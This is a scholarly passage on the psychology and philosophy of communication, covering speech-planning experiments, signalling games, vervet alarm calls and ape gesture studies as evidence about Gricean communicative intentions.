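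Researchers have observed people planning what they say. In an experiment that *Planning versus comprehension in turn-taking* (Bögels, Casillas and Levinson, 2018) followed up, 24 Dutch speakers answered quiz questions while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded electrical activity from their scalps. In some questions the key clue came early, as in "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" In others it came at the end, as in "Which character from the famous movies is also called 007?"

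About half a second after the clue, the recordings showed a positive shift in voltage. When the clue came early, the shift occurred on average 2.4 seconds before the question ended. The shift was smaller in another group of 30 people, who had to memorise the questions instead of answering them. The first group also answered sooner when the clue came early, on average 640 milliseconds after the question ended, compared with 950 milliseconds when it came late.

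A quiz is an unusual kind of conversation with short answers, so *Neural correlates of turn-taking in the wild* recorded people during spontaneous interviews. On average, they had heard enough to start planning an answer about a third of the way through the question, and a similar positive shift appeared about half a second later.

The shift may not reflect the choice of words alone. *Planning for language production* found a sustained positive shift in three experiments that compared giving a delayed response with giving none, and attributed it to participants' attention to the cue to speak. However the EEG is interpreted, the quicker answers to the early questions are evidence of advance planning. Bögels and colleagues also found that fast responders did less to anticipate the rest of the question, which suggests that preparing an answer interferes somewhat with listening.

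"Planning" in these experiments means getting words ready. A contestant who has "James Bond" ready two seconds early has surely prepared her answer, and she presumably wants to get it right. But the experiments don't show that she chose those words by thinking about their effect on the quizmaster. A well-trained parrot might also get its word ready early. The timing is strong evidence that people prepare what they say before they speak, at least when they answer questions, but it is little evidence either way on whether they reason from ends to means.

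### What the hearer can't see

If speakers reason about their hearers, they should take account of what their hearers know. William Horton and Boaz Keysar tested this in 1996 by asking people to describe a figure on a screen so that a listener could identify it. The figure might be a small circle with a larger circle nearby. The speaker could always see the larger circle, but the listener could see it in only one of the two conditions. In the other, calling the figure "small" would not help the listener much.

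Speakers who could take their time used words like "small" more when the listener could also see the larger circle. When they had to start speaking quickly, they used such words about as often whether or not the listener could see it. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan a description from their own point of view and then adjust it for the listener if they have time to check.

Keysar and Anne Henly later asked people to read out ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", and make a listener understand one of the two meanings. The speakers tried to convey the meaning with their voices but overestimated how often they had succeeded, apparently because knowing what they meant made it seem obvious.

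These results are evidence against the view that speakers work out in detail how each hearer will interpret each word. But the hurried speakers were still trying to get somebody to identify a circle, and they chose words that would have helped somebody who saw what they saw. They used their own view as a rough substitute for the listener's. Ayesha might do the same if she waved at Ben without noticing that his eyes were closed. Waving would be a poor way to get him to come over, but she would still have chosen it for that purpose.

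The unhurried speakers are better evidence for the recognition claim, because they adjusted their descriptions to what the listener could see before any misunderstanding. But knowing that someone can't see a circle is less demanding than intending him to recognise one's intention. A speaker who kept track of what others could see but had no concept of an intention could presumably make the same adjustment.

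### Slips and stock phrases

Slips of the tongue show what speakers had ready before they spoke. Linguists have collected thousands of them, and the psychologist Merrill Garrett noticed patterns in them. In a well-known example, someone who meant to say "She's already packed two trunks" said "She's already trunked two packs". The speaker must have had "trunk" ready before reaching the place where it belonged. The endings "-ed" and "-s" stayed in place while "pack" and "trunk" swapped, which suggests that building the grammatical frame of a sentence is partly separate from choosing the words that fill it.

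People can also catch slips before making them. Michael Motley and his colleagues got volunteers to mix up the first sounds of word pairs by having them read several similar pairs silently, then unexpectedly asking them to say one aloud. Some pairs, such as "tool kits", become mildly obscene when their first sounds swap. Volunteers made these obscene slips less often than harmless ones. Even when they said such a pair correctly, their skin showed signs of arousal, as if they had prepared the rude version and stopped it in time.

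A slip of the tongue can still communicate something. Suppose a passenger wants the driver to turn right but says "Left here", and the driver turns left. The words have their usual meaning and the driver understands them, yet the passenger didn't choose "left" as a means to anything. The slip is a counterexample to the goal claim if that claim requires speakers to have chosen their exact words, but not if it only requires them to be talking for some purpose, since the passenger was still trying to direct the driver. Una Stojnić uses slips to argue against a different view, that a speaker's intention determines which word she has uttered.

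Careful planning can also produce the wrong message. In another example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor wants his patient Mary to get her medication at six o'clock. It is five o'clock, but his watch stopped at four. He points at the room he thinks is Mary's and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives Jane the drug at seven. The doctor chose every word for a reason, so a mismatch between a speaker's words and aims doesn't show that the speaker didn't plan.

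Stock phrases are a better place to look for unplanned speech. When a waiter says "Enjoy your meal", customers sometimes reply "You too", although they know he isn't about to eat. This is a little like the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats, because the customer says the phrase despite knowing something that makes it pointless. The waiter's kind remark probably triggered the reply that usually follows one.

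Brain damage gives further evidence that people produce stock phrases differently from new sentences. The Victorian neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described patients who could hardly form a sentence but could still swear or say a familiar expression. They must have produced these phrases without assembling them word by word from a message.

Neither example shows that the speaker had no goal. A customer who says "You too" may well want to be polite, and habit may have supplied the wrong polite phrase. A patient who says "Hello" when his wife comes in may well be greeting her. When psychologists call speech automatic, they usually mean that the speaker didn't have to assemble it, and she could still have said it for a purpose. The best counterexample to the goal claim would be a stock phrase that communicated something and that the speaker would have uttered even if she had wanted nothing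 from it. "You too" comes close, but one would have to show that the customer would have said it even without wanting to be polite.

### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested how well people know what they have just said by letting them hear themselves say something else. Seventy-eight Swedish speakers, mostly students, took a Stroop test, in which they saw the names of colours in coloured letters and had to name the colour of the letters instead of reading the word. For example, the correct response to "green" in grey letters is "grey".

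Each participant wore a soundproofed headset with a microphone and heard their own voice through it. During the test, the experimenter secretly recorded the participant saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green), which sound similar in Swedish. On four of the 250 trials, when the participant said one of these words, the equipment blocked it and played the recording of the other. Then the screen showed the question "What did you say?"

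Lind and colleagues left out all trials after a participant first noticed a swap, because the participant then knew what to listen for. Of the 155 remaining trials, 92 had almost perfect timing. Participants noticed something odd in only 32% of those 92, and usually had no more than a vague suspicion. When the timing was worse, they noticed 56% of the time.

On 91 trials, counting both good and bad timing, the participant didn't notice the swap. Their responses fell into four groups:

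- On 35 trials, they reported the word they had heard and not the one they had said.
- On 15, they corrected themselves, for example by saying "I mean grey".
- On 27, they gave the word they had really said, but explained in an interview afterwards that they had been correcting a mistake.
- On the other 14, it was unclear what they believed.

In the first three groups, which make up 85% of the unnoticed swaps, participants apparently believed they had said the substitute. Lind and colleagues conclude that people listen to their own voices partly to find out what they mean, as well as to check that the right words came out. If speakers compared their words with a clear message they had in mind, they should have noticed the swap immediately.

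The experiment made the substitute easy to accept because the two words sound alike and the false one was always the word on the screen. Saying that word is the mistake people are most tempted to make in a Stroop test. Lind and colleagues agree that people would probably not believe they had said "mat" when asked to name a picture of a cat. They expect swaps to succeed in ordinary conversation too, since people talking have no list of correct answers, but this experiment used only single words.

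Participants could also think they had said a word without thinking they had meant it. Someone who hears herself say "green" and replies "I mean grey" is wrong about which word she said but right about which one she was trying to say. On 42 of the 91 trials, participants treated the substitute as a slip in this way. The 35 who simply reported "green" may have done the same, since the question on the screen was about what they had said. The experiment is therefore rather convincing evidence that people rely on hearing themselves to know what they have said, but much weaker evidence that they find out what they mean by listening.

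Lind and colleagues could reply that participants who corrected themselves didn't need to remember a message, because they could remember the colour on the screen and work out the right answer from that. That is true, so even with the corrections, the experiment doesn't prove whether or not there was a message. One of the two explanations Lind and colleagues allow is that speakers do monitor their speech plans internally, but the sound of their own voices can override this monitoring.

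### Is there a finished message before the words?

Daniel Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that speech usually doesn't begin with a finished message. If a message already contains everything the sentence will mean, something in the speaker must have composed it, and Dennett thought this leaves unexplained how people find something to say. He suggested that many scraps of language and half-formed aims compete at once and influence each other until something comes out. On this view, speakers may have no definite intention about what to say until the words themselves are definite.

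Dennett is right that we need to explain how people compose messages, but the explanation need not involve an inner speaker who already knows what to say. Cohen's program arrives at a request by searching for an operator with the right effect, and nothing in it understands the request in advance. Levelt's first stage could work similarly. Lind and colleagues present the word-swap experiment as support for Dennett's account. It fits that account, but it also fits a speaker who has a clear message and a poor memory of the word she just spoke. Lind and colleagues also accept that people sometimes know in detail what they are going to say, so the disagreement is partly about how often they do.

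A defender of intentions can accept much of Dennett's description, because an intention can be partial. Bratman's planners settle some things and leave the rest for later, and Cohen and Perrault's planner can begin to act before it has finished its plan. The woman outside the shop may have got as far as "Excuse me, is the..." before deciding whether to call it a shop or a bakery. She didn't plan her whole sentence, but from the beginning she wanted to know whether the place was open, and that guided the words she added.

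This reply is harder to apply when the speaker has not yet settled on the content itself. Suppose a dinner guest feels she should say something about the film everyone is discussing. She begins "I thought it was", and hears herself finish with "a bit pleased with itself". Her end was to join in, and speaking was her means to it. But on Grice's account, she must also intend the others to believe, or to recognise that she believes, that the film was a bit pleased with itself. She had no such intention when she began the sentence, because this opinion had not yet occurred to her.

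She may have formed the intention by the time she finished speaking. That may be enough for her to *mean* what she said, and she could defend her remark if challenged. But if she formed the intention only by hearing her own words, it can't explain why she chose them. The intention Grice describes would then result from her speaking, and the means-end reasoning that produced the words would have had a less specific aim. Nobody knows how much ordinary talk is like this. The contestants who had their answers ready early weren't speaking this way, and neither were the people in Keysar's experiments, who knew exactly what they had to get across.

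The production evidence therefore bears mainly on the recognition claim. Hurried speakers neglect even what the hearer can see, so it is unlikely that speakers always work out in advance how a particular hearer will recognise a particular intention. Someone can still hold the recognition claim by treating the intention as tacit, partial and sometimes late, but each of these qualifications gives the intention a smaller role in the choice of words.

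The evidence counts less against the goal claim. Most of the people in these studies were plainly trying to do something with their words, even when they misspoke or someone swapped their words. Slips would refute the claim only if it required speakers to choose every word as a means to their goal. Stock phrases threaten it only when people use them purely from habit, with no purpose in saying them.

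None of this counts against the capacity claim, because quiz contestants, tired diners and people who swap "trunk" and "pack" can all form intentions and reason about means. Patients who have lost most of their speech don't refute it either, because someone with damaged language can still be able to plan a shopping trip. The experiments also can't settle the origin claim, since everyone in them was using a language that other people had shaped over many generations. Testing whether a communicator needs the capacity at all requires studying communicators that may lack it.

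## Signals that work without intentions

The people in those experiments could all form intentions, so studying them can't show whether communication is possible without intentions. Philosophers have looked for an answer by studying much simpler senders and receivers, from vervet monkeys to imaginary players who choose how to act by drawing balls from urns.

### One lantern or two

In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis described a game with two players. The *sender* sees the state of the world but can only produce signals. The *receiver* sees only those signals and chooses how to act. Both want the receiver to do whatever suits the state. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the game with the story of Paul Revere, in which a church sexton hangs lanterns to warn American colonists which way the British are coming.

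Suppose the British are equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton can hang one lantern or two, and the colonists can prepare for either route. The sexton and the colonists each score 1 if the colonists prepare for the right route and 0 if they don't.

The sexton has four strategies. He can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, do the reverse, always hang one, or always hang two. The colonists also have four. They can take one lantern to mean land and two to mean sea, take them the other way round, always prepare for land, or always prepare for sea. The expected success of a pair of strategies is its average score over the two routes:

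- If the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and the colonists take the lanterns that way, they always succeed: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.
- If the colonists take the same lanterns the other way round, they always fail: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.
- If the sexton always hangs one lantern and the colonists always prepare for land, they succeed only when the British come by land: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

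The table gives the result for every pair.

| Sexton's strategy | Colonists: one = land, two = sea | Colonists: one = sea, two = land | Colonists: always land | Colonists: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only two of the sixteen pairs always succeed, and Lewis called these *signalling systems*. They are equally good, and a single lantern is no more suitable for land than for sea, so its meaning depends on which system the players use. But the players could also settle on a pair that sometimes fails. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and the colonists always prepare for land, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

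According to *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Lewis's players stay in a signalling system "by means of rational choice and common knowledge". The sexton hangs one lantern because he expects the colonists to prepare for a land attack, and they prepare for one because they expect him to use one lantern to signal it. These players have ends and choose signals as means to them, so this example gives no reason to doubt the goal claim.

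### Learning from lucky guesses

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that the players don't need to be rational or know anything about each other. Suppose the sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, each containing a "one lantern" ball and a "two lanterns" ball. The colonists have an urn for each signal, each containing a "land" ball and a "sea" ball. When the British come by land, the sexton draws a ball from his land urn and hangs up that number of lanterns. The colonists draw from the urn for the signal they see and prepare accordingly. Both sides then return their balls, and if the colonists prepared correctly, each side adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

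At first, the players guess and succeed half the time. Suppose their first success comes when the sexton hangs one lantern for land. His land urn now contains two "one lantern" balls and one "two lanterns" ball, while the colonists' one-lantern urn contains two "land" balls and one "sea" ball. The chance of success next time is 37/72, or about 51%.

This small change also affects which signal works for sea. If the British now come by sea and the sexton hangs one lantern, the probability that the colonists prepare for sea is only 1/3. If he hangs two, it is still 1/2. Over time, "two lanterns" balls therefore tend to accumulate in his sea urn. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, one can prove that players who learn this way in this simple game always end up with a signalling system.

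Natural selection can also make a population converge on one signalling system. Suppose 60% of the animals in a large population inherit one system and 40% inherit another. Animals meet at random, communicate perfectly if they share a system and fail if they don't, and have offspring in proportion to their success. An animal with the more common system succeeds 60% of the time, and one with the rarer system 40%. In the next generation, the more common system's share is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. In the two generations after that, it rises to 84% and then 96%.

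*Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) notes that models with large, randomly mixing populations always end with everyone using the same one of two signaling systems. But when simulated agents could choose their partners, some settled on a hybrid arrangement in which one agent sends signals in the first system and responds to signals in the second, while its partner does the reverse. They communicate perfectly, like a grandmother and grandson who each speak their own language and understand the other's.

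More complicated games are harder to learn. Barrett (2006) found that when a game has more than two states, learners can get stuck using one signal for several of them, especially if some states are more common than others. In Barrett's simulations, urn learning failed to produce a perfect system in 9.6% of runs with three states and signals, 21.9% with four, and 59.4% with eight. Other ways of learning, such as those that also penalise failure, do better.

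Like the recording parrot, the urn players have a target state (that the colonists prepare for the right route) but do not have it as an end. Useful signals can therefore arise and keep working without intentions, although the players in this example have only two things to talk about.

### Words as tools

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan applies a similar idea to human language. Jacob explains in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* that she understands a thing's function as the effect that accounts for its continued reproduction. People keep making screwdrivers because screwdrivers turn screws. Similarly, speakers keep saying "It's raining" when it rains, and hearers keep believing them, because this has benefited both often enough in the past. The function of a statement is to give the hearer a true belief, and that of an instruction is to get the hearer to follow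 it.

A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it. A screwdriver too rusty to turn screws is still for turning them, and a false statement still has the function of producing true beliefs. Millikan can therefore explain how a sign can misrepresent the world, which is difficult for anyone who thinks a sign means whatever it reliably occurs with.

On Millikan's account, the function of the station announcement comes from the history of such sentences. This function differs from the bored employee's purpose in making the announcement, just as a screwdriver's function can differ from its user's purpose, such as fixing a shelf. Millikan doesn't deny that speakers have purposes, so her theory is compatible with the goal claim. But it conflicts with the recognition claim, because she thinks people normally understand each other without considering anyone's intentions.

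Millikan likens understanding speech to perception. Rain sounds different on a roof, on snow and on water, yet people hear it as rain. She says that "It's raining!" is another way rain can sound, with English as the medium. A speaker translates her belief into a sentence, and the hearer translates the sentence back into a belief of his own. He can think about what she intends if the conversation runs into trouble, but he usually doesn't need to.

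Jacob, who defends a broadly Gricean view, objects that explaining why people communicate is different from explaining how they do it. One can explain why birds sing by describing how singing helped their ancestors, without knowing what happens in a bird's brain when it sings. Millikan's history of successful uses might likewise explain why people still say "It's raining" without explaining what happens in the mind of someone who understands it. That history could be correct even if hearers understand the sentence by working out what the speaker intends.

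Jacob also doubts that understanding is like perception. Anyone who sees a cup on a table sees roughly how big it is and where, but someone in the next room who hears "There is a cup on the table" may learn neither. People can also tell each other that there is no greatest integer, which nobody could perceive.

Jacob's best examples are sentences and phrases that leave something out. A man in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago. "John's book" could be the book John wrote, bought, lost or hates. Jacob argues that the hearer has to work out what the speaker has in mind.

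If the two people on the phone have been discussing Chicago, the hearer can take the remark to be about Chicago without thinking about the caller's mind. But if she has begun to wonder about the weather in Paris while he is still thinking about Chicago, she has to keep track of his thoughts as well as the topic to understand him. This seems to be a real problem for Millikan's view of hearers, but it isn't enough to establish Grice's, because the hearer can realise that the caller has Chicago in mind without recognising that he intends her to recognise this.

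In *Luck and the Value of Communication*, Hyska (2023) asks what recognising a speaker's intention adds if the hearer has already arrived at what the speaker wanted to get across. Recognising the intention may have made this success more likely, but that benefit is irrelevant once the hearer has succeeded. It may also help the hearer predict the speaker's behaviour, but that isn't a benefit to the transfer of information. Hyska answers that recognising the intention shows a kind of respect for the goal of transferring information. Even if this is right, it explains why such recognition is valuable, but not why communication would be impossible without it.

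### Monkeys that warn each other

The urn players have no minds at all, so a Gricean can say that their signalling is a different thing from communication between people. Armstrong tries to close this gap with animals that do have minds. He distinguishes purely natural communication, like that between bacteria, from *minded communication*, in which the participants' mental states explain what they send and how they respond. His main argument runs as follows:

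1. Communication is minded if the participants represent the world and flexibly control how they produce and respond to signals.
2. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls meet this condition.
3. Vervet monkeys can't form or recognise communicative intentions.
4. So minded communication doesn't require communicative intentions.

Premise 1 is slightly stronger than Armstrong's claim. He presents the two features as tests that give us some reason to think a system has a mind, and he relies on his own account of communication to supply what the tests leave out.

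The evidence for premise 2 began with observations of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they look up and take cover in a bush. When they hear the leopard call, they climb a tree, and when they hear the snake call, they look down or stand on their hind legs to search the ground. In 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported that vervets responded in these ways to recordings of the calls, so they were evidently responding to the call and not to a predator they had seen. However, a simple connection between each sound and an escape route could produce the same behaviour.

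The monkeys do not respond automatically, however. In Armstrong (2018), in *Provincialism in Pragmatics*, he describes what playback experiments and field observations revealed about each side:

- Vervets that see a predator call only if they take suitable listeners to be present. These may be any other vervets, or only relatives and close associates.
- Vervets that hear a call largely ignore it if that caller has been unreliable before, or is obviously wrong now.

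Context and learning also appear to matter. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* found that males' barks during encounters with other groups sounded very like their barks at predators on the ground, so a listener may not be able to tell what is happening from the sound alone. *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling* mentions that South African vervets also use alarm calls during fights within and between groups. The study exposed wild vervets to unfamiliar soft toys, sometimes while playing a known adult's alarm calls, and reports preliminary evidence that they can learn from a single exposure.

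Other primates take even more account of their audience. Armstrong reports that male Thomas langurs, monkeys from Sumatra, keep giving alarm calls until every other member of the group has given one too. Wild chimpanzees direct alarm calls at group members who haven't yet seen the danger.

*An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* describes experiments in the forests of Ivory Coast with realistic models of vipers. The monkey that discovered the snake usually called and stayed nearby until others arrived. Monkeys generally called more when their audience was smaller, and less if they had already heard an alarm. Those that found the snake without having heard an alarm called more when socially important individuals were there, and more calls brought more monkeys to the spot.

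These results could mean that the mangabeys were trying to inform others, or that they were more frightened when they had few companions and less shocked by the snake after hearing an earlier alarm. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* is more helpful because it tested for fear directly. It compared calling in the 30 seconds before and after new individuals joined chimpanzees that had seen a model snake, and also considered how close the callers were to the snake. It concluded that the calls met key criteria for intentional signalling.

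One objection to premise 2 is that vervets have a small, mostly inborn set of calls, which they seem to use like a code. Armstrong replies that a fixed set of signals can still convey different things on different occasions. The leopard call is about a leopard here and now, so it conveys something different whenever the monkeys move. Even an animal that can't invent new calls can decide when to call or whether to believe a call.

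Armstrong defends premise 3 by pointing out that, despite a great deal of research, vervets have shown no sign of metarepresentation or of forming intentions about how their calls affect other minds. This is evidence that vervets lack these abilities only if researchers would probably have noticed them, but it seems fair to ask Griceans for some reason to think vervets have them. Griceans could instead lower the requirements for a communicative intention, as Moore does. Armstrong is sympathetic to Moore's aims but argues that Moore's use of the term removes what was distinctive about Grice's account.

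Armstrong also has an evolutionary argument. Most explanations of how our ancestors came to think about other minds appeal to activities like hunting together, catching cheats or teaching skills. According to Armstrong, groups that did these things must already have been able to share what was on their minds. The ability to think about thoughts would then have improved a kind of communication that already existed. He allows that a solitary animal could in principle have evolved the ability to check its own reasoning, but our ancestors were too vulnerable to live alone.

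This argument depends on what the earlier groups must have been able to do. An ape that competes with others for food might benefit from predicting what they will do, whether or not it can tell them anything. Armstrong would reply that apes compete in this way only if they live in stable groups, and that minded communication holds those groups together. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how primates evolved, not about what communication is.

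### Matching what is in two minds

If communicative intentions don't distinguish communication from other ways of affecting minds, something else must. A colleague whose nervous twitches reveal that he broke a cup isn't communicating that he broke it. Armstrong's explanation is that the twitches inform people, but that isn't why he twitches. In minded communication, participants produce and respond to signals as they do because this coordinates their mental states.

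Armstrong calls his account *representational coordination*. It takes Lewis's game and adds a mind at each end, so that the sender's policy goes from what she represents to a signal, and the receiver's goes from the signal to what he represents. The policies must meet three conditions:

1. *They adopt this pair of policies when they could have adopted another.* A vervet could have used the eagle call for leopards, and others could have learned to take it that way.
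2. *The contents match.* What the sender represents and what the receiver comes to represent must be true or accurate in the same or overlapping circumstances. If a vervet calls because it sees an eagle but a listener thinks of a leopard, or thinks only that somebody has called, they have not coordinated.
3. *Neither would benefit from changing its policy alone.* A vervet that started using the leopard call for eagles would send its relatives up trees, where eagles could catch them.

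The lantern game shows why condition 3 isn't enough without condition 2. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and the colonists always prepare for land, neither side can gain by changing alone. But when the sexton sees the British coming by sea, the colonists end up believing that the British are coming by land.

None of the three conditions requires thoughts about thoughts, so vervets can meet them. People who communicate in Grice's way can meet them too, and Armstrong regards Gricean communication as a special case of representational coordination. He also thinks honeybees may qualify, because they seem to dance less about food when the route is dangerous for other bees. He calls this evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

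Armstrong counts more things as communication than Grice did. He accepts that Herod communicates with Salome by presenting her with John's head, and considers this an advantage of his account. But other cases are harder to accept. *Expression unleashed* (Heintz and Scott-Phillips 2022) describes a dinner guest who would like more wine but thinks it rude to ask. When her hosts aren't looking, she moves her empty glass to where they will notice it. She does this because of its effect on their minds, and they end up representing what she represents, that the glass is empty. Armstrong could say that the hosts are just noticing a glass, not following a policy for responding to signals. Still, the case suggests he needs to say more about what makes a response part of a shared system.

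### What the monkeys leave standing

Armstrong's argument does not refute the goal claim, even if all his premises are true. He says that animals with minds vary their behaviour according to the drawbacks and benefits they expect, and that they can decide whether to act. He also allows that they have intentions of a simpler kind. A vervet that calls because it expects the others to escape has an end and chooses a means to it, though it doesn't need the others to recognise what it is trying to do.

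It is less clear that vervets call for this reason. The audience effect might come from an evolved rule, such as "call if there is a leopard and a relative is nearby". A vervet following such a rule would take account of its audience without representing anyone's escape. A devaluation test would provide better evidence, but researchers would need a way to change how much a vervet values the effect of its call.

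The goal claim holds whether vervets weigh costs and benefits or follow a fixed rule. If they weigh costs and benefits, they have ends. If they follow a fixed rule, they lack the flexible control that premise 2 attributes to them, and Armstrong's counterexample fails. The urn players and the bacteria communicate without ends, but they don't use a language.

Alarm calls aren't language either, so they can't refute the recognition claim. But they cast doubt on a common reason for believing it, which is that communication between minds is impossible without intentions to be recognised. If vervets communicate without such intentions, a Gricean has to explain why language needs them. Armstrong says in a note that communicative intentions are probably important for how people communicate but may not be necessary even for linguistic communication as such. He suggests that they are especially useful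 when people need to talk to many different kinds of people about things far away in space or time.

Vervets have a few calls, while people constantly produce new sentences. The urn players learn a signal by repeatedly succeeding with it, and selection can act only on signals that have already been used. Nobody can learn a sentence this way before anyone has said it. Even a language with only three-word sentences and 100 choices for each word would have a million sentences.

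The difficulty is smaller if signals have parts, because learners of the tiny language then need to master only 300 words and a rule for combining them. Work on signals with meaningful parts, such as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), is therefore important for extending the lantern game to language. Millikan's theory also offers a promising answer. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching its surroundings, so when a chameleon sits on a pattern no chameleon has encountered before, its new colouring still has the function of matching that pattern. Similarly, a new sentence could get its function from words and constructions with long histories. This would explain how a new sentence can have a function, but not how speakers put one together or why hearers should believe it.

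### Why people can talk about anything

Heintz and Scott-Phillips think that trust is the main problem. On their view, animal communication is usually on a "leash" because it lasts only while it benefits both sides on average. Poisonous butterflies, for example, have wing patterns that warn predators not to eat them. Harmless butterflies can copy the pattern, but the warning stops working if too many do. If a bird gains 1 from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 4 from eating a poisonous one, avoiding the pattern benefits the bird only while fewer than 80% of the butterflies that have it are harmless.

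Combining words makes this problem worse because it lets speakers lie about more things, such as past and future events, distant places and medical diagnoses, which hearers often can't check. This gives hearers a reason to stop listening. Heintz and Scott-Phillips argue that they keep listening because human expression depends on informative intentions, roughly in Sperber and Wilson's sense, and on the ability to reveal and recognise them.

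In one example, Mary wants Peter to know that some berries are edible. She could eat some while he is watching. She would then have an informative intention, but Peter could learn about the berries without noticing that intention. Or she could catch his eye, mime eating and pat her stomach. The mime is evidence that Mary wants Peter to think the berries are edible, but it is not direct evidence that they are, so he can believe her or not.

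Mary's second method doesn't require any berries in her hand, so she could use it for things she can't show him. Heintz and Scott-Phillips think this makes human expression open-ended. The mental abilities involved deal only with what communicators intend, but people can have intentions about anything, so these abilities let them communicate about anything. Heintz and Scott-Phillips consider it highly plausible that other primates also have informative intentions and carry them out in Mary's first way. In their view, humans differ in making such intentions obvious.

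On their account, this evolved in humans because our ancestors chose whom to work with, and so had to look after their reputations. Informing a partner could help both of them hunt or build a shelter, but someone who kept demanding attention for nothing would lose listeners. People who made their intention obvious put their reputations at stake, which gave others a reason to expect something worth hearing. Listeners also became vigilant about who was competent and honest, so they could understand a claim without accepting it.

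This explains a lot about human communication, but vigilance need not involve thinking about intentions. Vervets disregard callers who have been wrong before. Humans could in principle have done something similar by tracking how reliable each speaker was, including on new subjects. Heintz and Scott-Phillips would probably answer that people must interpret a new message before they can decide whether to believe it. That is true of Mary's mime, because patting one's stomach has no fixed meaning. But if she says "These berries are edible", Peter can understand the sentence from his knowledge of English and doubt it because Mary has been wrong about berries before.

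Their account therefore supports a version of the origin claim better than it supports the recognition claim. People may have needed to recognise each other's intentions before they could develop a language for talking about anything, even if speakers can now use many of its sentences without such intentions. Recognising intentions is still useful when speakers convey more than their words mean. Heintz and Scott-Phillips point out that a speaker can use "It's raining" to tell someone to take an umbrella, or to let him know that his parents won't be visiting after all. A hearer who knew only the sentence's function would learn that it was raining but not that his parents weren't coming.

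## Infants, great apes and autistic speakers

It is hard to tell whether a vervet that gives an alarm call wants anything, partly because researchers can't easily give it what it may be calling for. Great apes and small children are easier to study because they often ask people for things, so an experimenter can decide what they get and watch what they do next.

*Persistence in gestural communication predicts sociality in wild chimpanzees* repeats an example of what researchers look for. A child whines while struggling to open a cabinet, and its mother comes and opens it. The whining brought help, but the child may only have been upset. If the child turns from the cabinet to its mother and whines at her, it seems to be asking for help.

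### Four signs that a signal is a means

Psychologists studying infants in the 1970s listed signs that a child is using a signal as a means to an end, and researchers who study apes adopted the list. *Inferential Communication* names monitoring someone's attention, alternating one's gaze, persisting and elaborating. *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* also mentions waiting for a response. None of these signs is conclusive, because a simpler process could produce each one.

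- *Checking attention.* The child looks back and forth between the cabinet and its mother, or gestures only when she is watching. But it may just have learned that gestures pay off when there is a face in front of it. Leavens and Hopkins (2004), in *What is intentional communication and how do you measure it?*, require only that the signaller adjust to "the behavioral correlates of attention". An animal can do that without any idea of what attention is.
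- *Waiting.* The signaller pauses and watches the other person, apparently expecting something. But a rat that has pressed a lever also goes to the food tray and waits.
- *Persisting.* The signaller carries on until it gets a result. But whatever set off the signal, such as the sight of food, may still be there. The recording parrot persisted too, and it was asking for juice that it no longer wanted.
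- *Changing the signal.* The signaller tries a new gesture when the first one fails. A single fixed response can't explain this, but animals generally vary their behaviour more when something that used to bring food stops working. The recording parrot also switched words after enough failures.

The signs are more convincing if they depend on what the signaller gets. A chimpanzee that keeps begging when given other food, and stops when it gets a banana, is behaving as though it wanted a banana. Experiments on this resemble devaluation tests, except that they vary what the animal receives instead of how much it wants it.

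### Half a banana

Leavens, Russell and Hopkins (2005), in *Intentionality as Measured in the Persistence and Elaboration of Communication by Chimpanzees*, showed 29 chimpanzees a banana and some commercial chow, which they liked much less. An experimenter then gave them the whole banana, half of it, or the chow. The chimpanzees kept signalling and varied their signals unless they got the whole banana. Leavens and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees had been communicating about a specific item.

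Cartmill and Byrne (2007), in *Orangutans Modify Their Gestural Signaling According to Their Audience's Comprehension*, used a similar design to test whether orangutans distinguish between two kinds of failure. Six adult females in two zoos could see a food they liked (bread or bananas) and one they usually ignored (leeks or celery). A keeper sat facing each orangutan for 30 seconds without reacting. He then handed over all the good food, half of it, or the bad food, and sat still for another minute. Each orangutan experienced each outcome once.

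Five of the six stopped signalling once they had all of the good food, and the sixth made only one more attempt, by offering an object in exchange. All six kept signalling after the other two outcomes. When they had received half of the good food, they tended to repeat gestures they had already used. When they had received leeks or celery, they used more kinds of gesture, tried more new ones and avoided repeating earlier ones. Cartmill and Byrne compare this to charades, in which a player repeats a mime when the team's guesses are close and tries a different one when they are completely wrong.

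The Law of Effect offers a simpler explanation of this difference. If food strengthens whatever gesture came before it, half a banana would make an orangutan repeat its gestures and a stick of celery would not. But on this account a whole banana should have produced even more repetition, and it produced almost none. Perhaps the orangutans with a whole banana were busy eating. Cartmill and Byrne reply that the orangutans gestured more after getting half of the good food than after getting food they didn't want, so eating doesn't simply suppress gestures. This is a reasonable answer, though a whole banana takes longer to eat than half.

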